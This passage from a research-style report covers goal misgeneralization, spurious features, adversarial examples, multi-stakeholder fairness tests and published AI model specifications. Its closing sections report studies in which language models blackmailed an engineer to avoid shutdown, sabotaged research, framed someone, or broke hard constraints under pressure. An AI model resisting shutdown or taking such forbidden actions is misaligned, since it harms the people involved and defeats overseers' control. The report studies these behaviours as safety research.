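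After scrubbing, a probe could still read the task from the image features, so the models still had the information, but it no longer determined the movement. However, Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by its success on crossed trials, so a designer without such trials would not know how much scrubbing to apply.

An agent can also rely too heavily on the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robots that respond to a familiar instruction with a familiar movement, even when the camera shows that the object is somewhere else. The intended policy uses the instruction to identify the object and the image to locate it.

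### Choosing among policies that already exist

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model in which reinforcement learning would predictably go wrong. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. Each question began with a label, A or B, and the questions were otherwise the same. "Alice" correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model gave its character's name with each answer, and at first it used each name about half the time.

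The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma's 0.65, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. The model kept its ability to answer the other questions. Training seems to have changed which of the two policies the model used while leaving the policies themselves much as they were. This was enough to change the model's behaviour on questions outside the training set.

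A simplified calculation shows how this selection works. Suppose training can change only the weights w₁, w₂ and so on with which a model uses a fixed set of policies. Each weight depends on an adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit means a larger weight. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training tasks, and the whole mixture earns r̄, training changes that policy's logit at the rate

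wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Rewards on other tasks do not appear in the formula. The starting weight does, which matters when two policies earn the same reward. Here is an invented mixture for CoinRun, with an average reward of 0.8:

| Policy | Starting weight | Reward in training | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Run right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Wander | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 |

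Both successful policies gain weight as wandering loses it, but running right gains faster because it started with more. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio between the weights of two equally successful policies always shifts further towards the one that started ahead. A small initial preference can therefore grow even though both policies earn the same reward.

They also built a model with three policies, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions mostly selected the 2025 policy, and further training on 2026 questions selected the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because none of the policies answered them. The researchers call the model deliberately artificial. It shows that training can select behaviour in this way, but not that ordinary language models contain such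 separate policies.

### Is it a goal or a feature?

Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not anything inside the agent represents the goal. They extend this to image classifiers, and interpret a wolf detector that responds to snow as having the goal of detecting snow. Describing the detector this way adds no information beyond the fact that it relies on snow.

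The word "goal" is more useful when an agent reaches the same outcome by different actions. Langosco and colleagues formalise this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for a target or that it is following a fixed rule with no target. In a small grid world, their measure gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the target's old position after the target had moved. It gave a probability of 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

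An observer can know that an agent has a goal without knowing which one. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right, so the researchers made the wall permeable to find out. The agent went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values when the character was just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part of the agent that chooses actions.

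"Move right" could be a goal or a simple response to the screen. Testing the agent on a level where an obstacle forces a long detour to the left before it can reach the right-hand end would help distinguish the two. An agent that took the detour would be treating the end as a destination, while one that kept pressing against the obstacle would only be moving right. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related criterion, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

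Another test, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), is whether the agent would do just as well with a different policy if the outcome were guaranteed. For the model that searches the web, one could put the search results in the prompt. If the model still searched whenever the cue appeared, its aim would not be to obtain information, and the cue would be better described as a feature the policy responds to.

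Consistent choices are weaker evidence that an agent has stable goals than they seem. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or one and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They fitted a score to each object for each agent. For 89.7% of the pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A simple model that added up values for an object's colour and shape also predicted the agents' choices well, and an agent that just moved towards the object with the higher total would choose consistently.

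Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective answer to which goal an agent has. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may be aware only of something yellow. All of these descriptions fit what the mouse does. They are right that no finite set of tests picks out a single description, but a designer usually needs only to rule out the descriptions that would imply different behaviour where people will use the agent.

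By that standard, the word "feature" is enough to describe the robot and search cue cases, since the crossed tests predict the failure without any claim about what the model is trying to achieve. There is more reason to say the sphere agent has a goal, because it kept up with a moving partner around obstacles.

### When both goals earned full reward

The original description of CoinRun gives the agent's goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level", which does not specify what the agent should do when the coin is somewhere else. The reward function is more helpful because it rewards touching the coin wherever the coin is. A set of labelled photographs, by contrast, does not specify the correct label for a new kind of picture. But someone who used the coin only to mark the finishing line could have written the same reward function, and would be happy with an agent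 that ran past a misplaced coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither object is a yellow line, so the original reward does not determine which choice is right, and the researchers call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines. Brown and Young's agents mostly chose by shape instead of color, so a designer could not have relied on getting either result.

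A designer can avoid judging after the fact by writing down, before the test, how much reward each outcome in the new situation should earn. The designer should also say how low a reward counts as failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues require the agent to earn low reward in the new situation but never formally define "low".

That requirement also means that an agent cannot misgeneralize until the situations diverge. The agent that runs right does nothing wrong on the training levels. But it already has the tendency to ignore a misplaced coin, and moving the coin only reveals it. There is good reason to correct such a tendency even before it leads to a mistake.

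Whether the tendency is a fault depends on where people will use the agent. If every level it plays has the coin at the right-hand end, running right is a good way to collect coins. The sphere agent's habit of following would also be harmless if its partners were always experts.

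## When the designer's intention is itself incomplete

A designer can decide in advance what an agent should do when the coin is somewhere new, but only after thinking of that situation and forming a view about it. Some situations occur to nobody beforehand. Sometimes the designer cares about the answer but has no opinion on how the model should reach it, and sometimes the designer shares the decision with other people.

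### A fork with six tines

Suppose a designer trains a network to recognise forks, using pictures of forks with three, four or five tines, along with spoons and knives. At least three rules fit those pictures, but they give different answers for other forks.

| Object | "Three to five tines" | "Three or more tines" | "Two or more tines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tines | fork | fork | fork |
| Six tines | not a fork | fork | fork |
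| Two tines | not a fork | not a fork | fork |

A designer who has never thought about six tines may still have intended an answer, because people often intend more than they have thought about. Someone who asks for a fork means to include forks they have never seen, and a two-tined carving fork counts because English speakers call it a fork. The network's purpose can also determine the answer. A machine that sorts cutlery in a canteen should put a six-tined fork with the other forks, while an inspection system in a factory that makes only three- to five-tined forks should reject it.

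Sometimes neither the word nor the purpose helps, and the designer's answer depends on how the question is worded. Then there was no earlier intention for the network to match. The answer is a new decision that later versions of the network should follow, but the old version had not failed.

If the network got an existing intention wrong, the designer should correct the network. If the designer has only just decided what they want, they should also change the specification and tell anyone who relied on the old behaviour. Methods that ask a person to choose between two candidate rules do not distinguish these cases, because the person may be reporting an intention they already had or forming a new one. One check is to ask several colleagues what the network should do, wording the question differently each time, before any of them sees its answer. If they all agree, the intention probably already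 existed.

An input can also be new to the network even though the designer's intention clearly covers it. A network trained only on forks with three or five tines might fail on one with four, but the right answer would still be obvious to anyone.

### The same answers for different reasons

Two models that agree on every possible input rely on the same features, even if they calculate the answer differently. For example, one program might decide whether a whole number is even by looking at the last digit, and another by dividing by two. Both are always correct, and they rely on the same feature, because changing the last digit from even to odd changes both outputs, and changing any other digit changes neither.

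In practice, disputes usually concern models that give the same answer on every input anyone has tried. Suppose one lending model uses income and another uses postcode, and they gave the same answer for all 10,000 past applicants because the richer applicants lived in particular postcodes. Changing only the postcode on an application could change the second model's answer but not the first's.

There is a good case for judging such models by their outputs. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, point out that engineers already assess security, reliability and software correctness by giving a system varied inputs and comparing its outputs with what they expect. They argue that the more varied the tests a model passes, the harder it is for it to be right for the wrong reason. Outputs also affect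 applicants directly, and they are easier to check than reasons, since heat maps and probes can both highlight features that a model does not use.

A model that is right for unintended reasons may go wrong in new situations, which is the usual argument for examining its reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this problem as one reason why the company's language models do not fully follow its written guidelines. The argument does not really conflict with judging models by their outputs, because the reasons serve as evidence about untested outputs.

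A rejected applicant may be entitled to a decision that does not depend on where they live, even if a model that used income would also have rejected them. In that case the postcode model has failed, although it gave every actual applicant the same answer as the income model. Testers can detect this failure by changing the postcode on an application and checking whether the decision changes, so judging a model by its outputs is enough if the tests include such edits. The internal calculation still matters to someone who plans to retrain the model, because two models that agree now may change differently. This is a reason for caution about the next version, but it does not make the present one a failure.

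### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks can also rely on image patterns that, unlike an applicant's postcode on a form, people cannot see. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts a well-known case in which a change too faint to notice made a network label a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and many first assumed these inputs worked because networks had learned random noise in their training data.

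In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that many of these faint patterns are real evidence about the label. In their definition, a feature f is a number computed from the image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y × f is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every image. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the adversary can lower y × f by 0.5 on each image. The average then falls to −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust, and its correlation with the label is negative on the altered images.

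They tested the idea by building a training set in which only the faint patterns matched the labels:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network outputs "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on these photographs alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

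In one version, each image got a random new class. In the other, the new class followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
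| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because a network that had learned what dogs look like from those training images would call every dog in the test set a cat. It would score close to zero, while guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence. Gabriel Goh showed in a reply that a network could get a small part of that accuracy from visible features, because the alterations had also changed those a little.

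In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use such patterns, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs" and argues that researchers should count them separately. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit real evidence, while others are plain errors. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that the first kind exists and that networks will keep using the evidence behind it unless training discourages them.

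"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that an animal's ears are no more natural a feature to a network trained for accuracy than an equally predictive pattern that nobody can see. That explains why networks use such patterns, but a designer still has to decide whether networks should use them.

### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner thinks the choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact. An artefact helps with prediction, but it comes at least partly from how the data were observed or processed. For example, lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is and how bright it is, but the flare's shape depends on the lens. In the Gibbs phenomenon, a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a sudden jump in a signal overshoots near the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but is misleading about how high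 the signal goes.

A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see markings on plumage that looks plain to most people. These markings may explain why one male attracts more mates than another. Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people find "green" a natural basis for prediction because evolution shaped what they notice. A network with a different history might start from different features and still predict well.

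Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flare is normally a defect, but J. J. Abrams wanted it in his *Star Trek* film, where one fan counted 721 flares. Buckner suggests three ways to investigate a suspicious pattern:

- **Origin:** find out which design choices produce it. Researchers traced a checkerboard pattern in generated images to one step in the generator, and could then reduce it.
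- **Triangulation:** see whether very different methods find the same pattern in the same data.
- **Intervention:** see whether acting on the pattern changes the thing itself. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a visual disturbance, when cycling through a certain sunlit forest. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest, but treating it would have changed nothing about the trees.

Triangulation gives fairly good support for Ilyas and colleagues' patterns. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also more easily fooled by examples made for the original network. But the networks in such comparisons learn from the same kind of photographs, so if a camera had left a faint trace in all the pictures of one class, every design could find it. Exposing an artefact of the data like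 this requires pictures from another source, because varying the method can expose only artefacts of the method.

These questions are most pressing when designers want a model to do better than any person, because they then can't use human-likeness as the standard. Buckner's example is predicting the shape a protein folds into. In its first competition, AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such systems use complicated patterns spread along the whole protein, which people may never grasp. The designers wanted correct shapes and had no view on which of these patterns the system should use.

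The designers' purpose can still provide a standard for judging features. If they want to predict the shapes of more proteins of the same kind, any pattern that keeps predicting them accurately is acceptable. If they want to design a drug, they need to know what happens when a chemist changes the protein, and a pattern that is only correlated with a certain shape may not help. Designers also cannot accept every feature that improves accuracy, because they might reject some of them if they could see them. For example, networks can identify patients' race from X-rays using signs that radiologists cannot find.

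### When several people have a say

This report has so far treated the designer as one person with one purpose, but a lending model involves at least a bank, a regulator and applicants, who may want different things from it. Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose that each party write its own stress test, a set of examples with the answers that party considers right and a minimum score. A model is then fair only "with respect to" the tests it passes. They think anyone who hears a claim of fairness should ask which examples it rests on and who collected them.

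Lopez-Paz and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness. Lopez-Paz and colleagues complain that both sides argued about formulas and said little about which defendants to test. One party could instead write a test with defendants from another state, and another could write one whose labels record whether people reoffended rather than whether the police arrested them again.

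A test can consist of a single example. Google's software once gave photographs of Black people a non-human label. One such mistake hardly affects average accuracy but may be enough to make a system unacceptable. Some parties can also keep their tests private, so developers cannot train a model to pass them.

The proposal makes disagreements visible but can't resolve them. Suppose two groups label the same 100 online comments as acceptable or abusive, and disagree about 30. Any output for a disputed comment is an error according to one of the groups, so their error counts add up to at least 30. If each group requires 90% accuracy, they tolerate only 20 errors between them, and no model can pass both tests. If each requires 85%, a model can pass both only by matching each group's labels on exactly 15 of the disputed comments and making no errors on the other 70. Someone still has to decide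 whether that compromise is fair or arbitrary. Lopez-Paz and colleagues deliberately leave open how to combine results into an overall score.

They also restrict the tests to real examples, because a dishonest party could otherwise fabricate inputs to make any system fail. This rules out counterfactual edits, such as the same application with a different postcode, a drawback they do not discuss. A better rule might allow edits if the party publishes the original and edited versions together. Some parties also cannot run a test at all, since a bank, for example, is unlikely to let applicants query its lending system.

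### Written specifications

AI companies have started to publish their intentions for language models. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, written mainly for people, in 2024, and its *Model Release Notes* record an update on August 18, 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and is written mainly for the models themselves.

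Both documents help when parties disagree. OpenAI ranks its own rules above instructions from developers, who build products on the model, and ranks developers above users. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user who then asks for three. Either answer would be reasonable without a rule, but the ranking makes one haiku correct. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, the businesses that use its models, and end users. Under both schemes, people who are affected by an answer but aren't part of the conversation give no instructions. They depend on the companies' other rules to protect them, and on whatever influence public feedback has.

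Neither company claims to have foreseen everything. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution, which needs later rulings on cases its writers did not anticipate. The August update clarified what a model should do when a question rests on a false premise. OpenAI says that a clear public target helps people tell a bug from a feature, but also that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the document, it may change either one. Changing the document is sensible if the behaviour reveals a case the company had not decided. If it had already decided, the change would relabel a failure as a success without changing the model, though a dated public record at least allows outsiders to notice this.

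The same choice arises when models describe their own principles. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains language models so that their stated principles match their responses, and it can change the responses, the stated principles or both. This consistency makes a model easier to predict, but the model may still follow principles its designers never wanted.

### Does training on the text change what models respond to?

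A model does not always behave as its developer's published intentions say it should. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the company's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers and may have favoured those like its own. Most of the prompts were simple everyday requests.

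*BMMS* (2026) tested whether models follow the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec, its strictest rules, when pressured to break them. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of these constraints and a newer OpenAI model violated 31.7%, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for two models whose developers had no part in writing the Model Spec. Good behaviour under a specification can evidently have sources other than the specification itself.

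Both studies measure outputs, so they cannot show which features led to those outputs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. The researchers tested models in fictional scenarios where a model working on its own could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant avoided the bad action in both sets of examples, so examples of the right action alone taught the model much less than the designers intended.

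In a less similar training set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These results suggest that the models learned to respond to something more general than the details of the scenarios.

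However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found little benefit from a related method. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well and another on documents about AIs that chose badly. The copies differed on multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but they did not differ on average on tests where they acted as agents. The documents described invented scenarios rather than a specification, and the models had no other safety training, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. On blackmail, which both studies tested, the copy trained on good examples did behave better.

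Evidence from outside the work on specifications also suggests that training can instil a belief that affects unrelated decisions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to speak as a person talking to a counsellor still held the belief behind those reactions, at 44% to 88% of its original strength, when they returned to the role of assistant. The belief changed their choices in other tasks, and stating it in the prompt had similar effects.

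Researchers would have to edit the features a model acts on, before and after training, to find out whether a constitution changes which ones it uses. Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the name was not Claude. The name should not affect whether sabotage is wrong. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they probably still rely on the name to some extent. Researchers could measure how much by repeating the sabotage test under several names, with and without the constitutional training.
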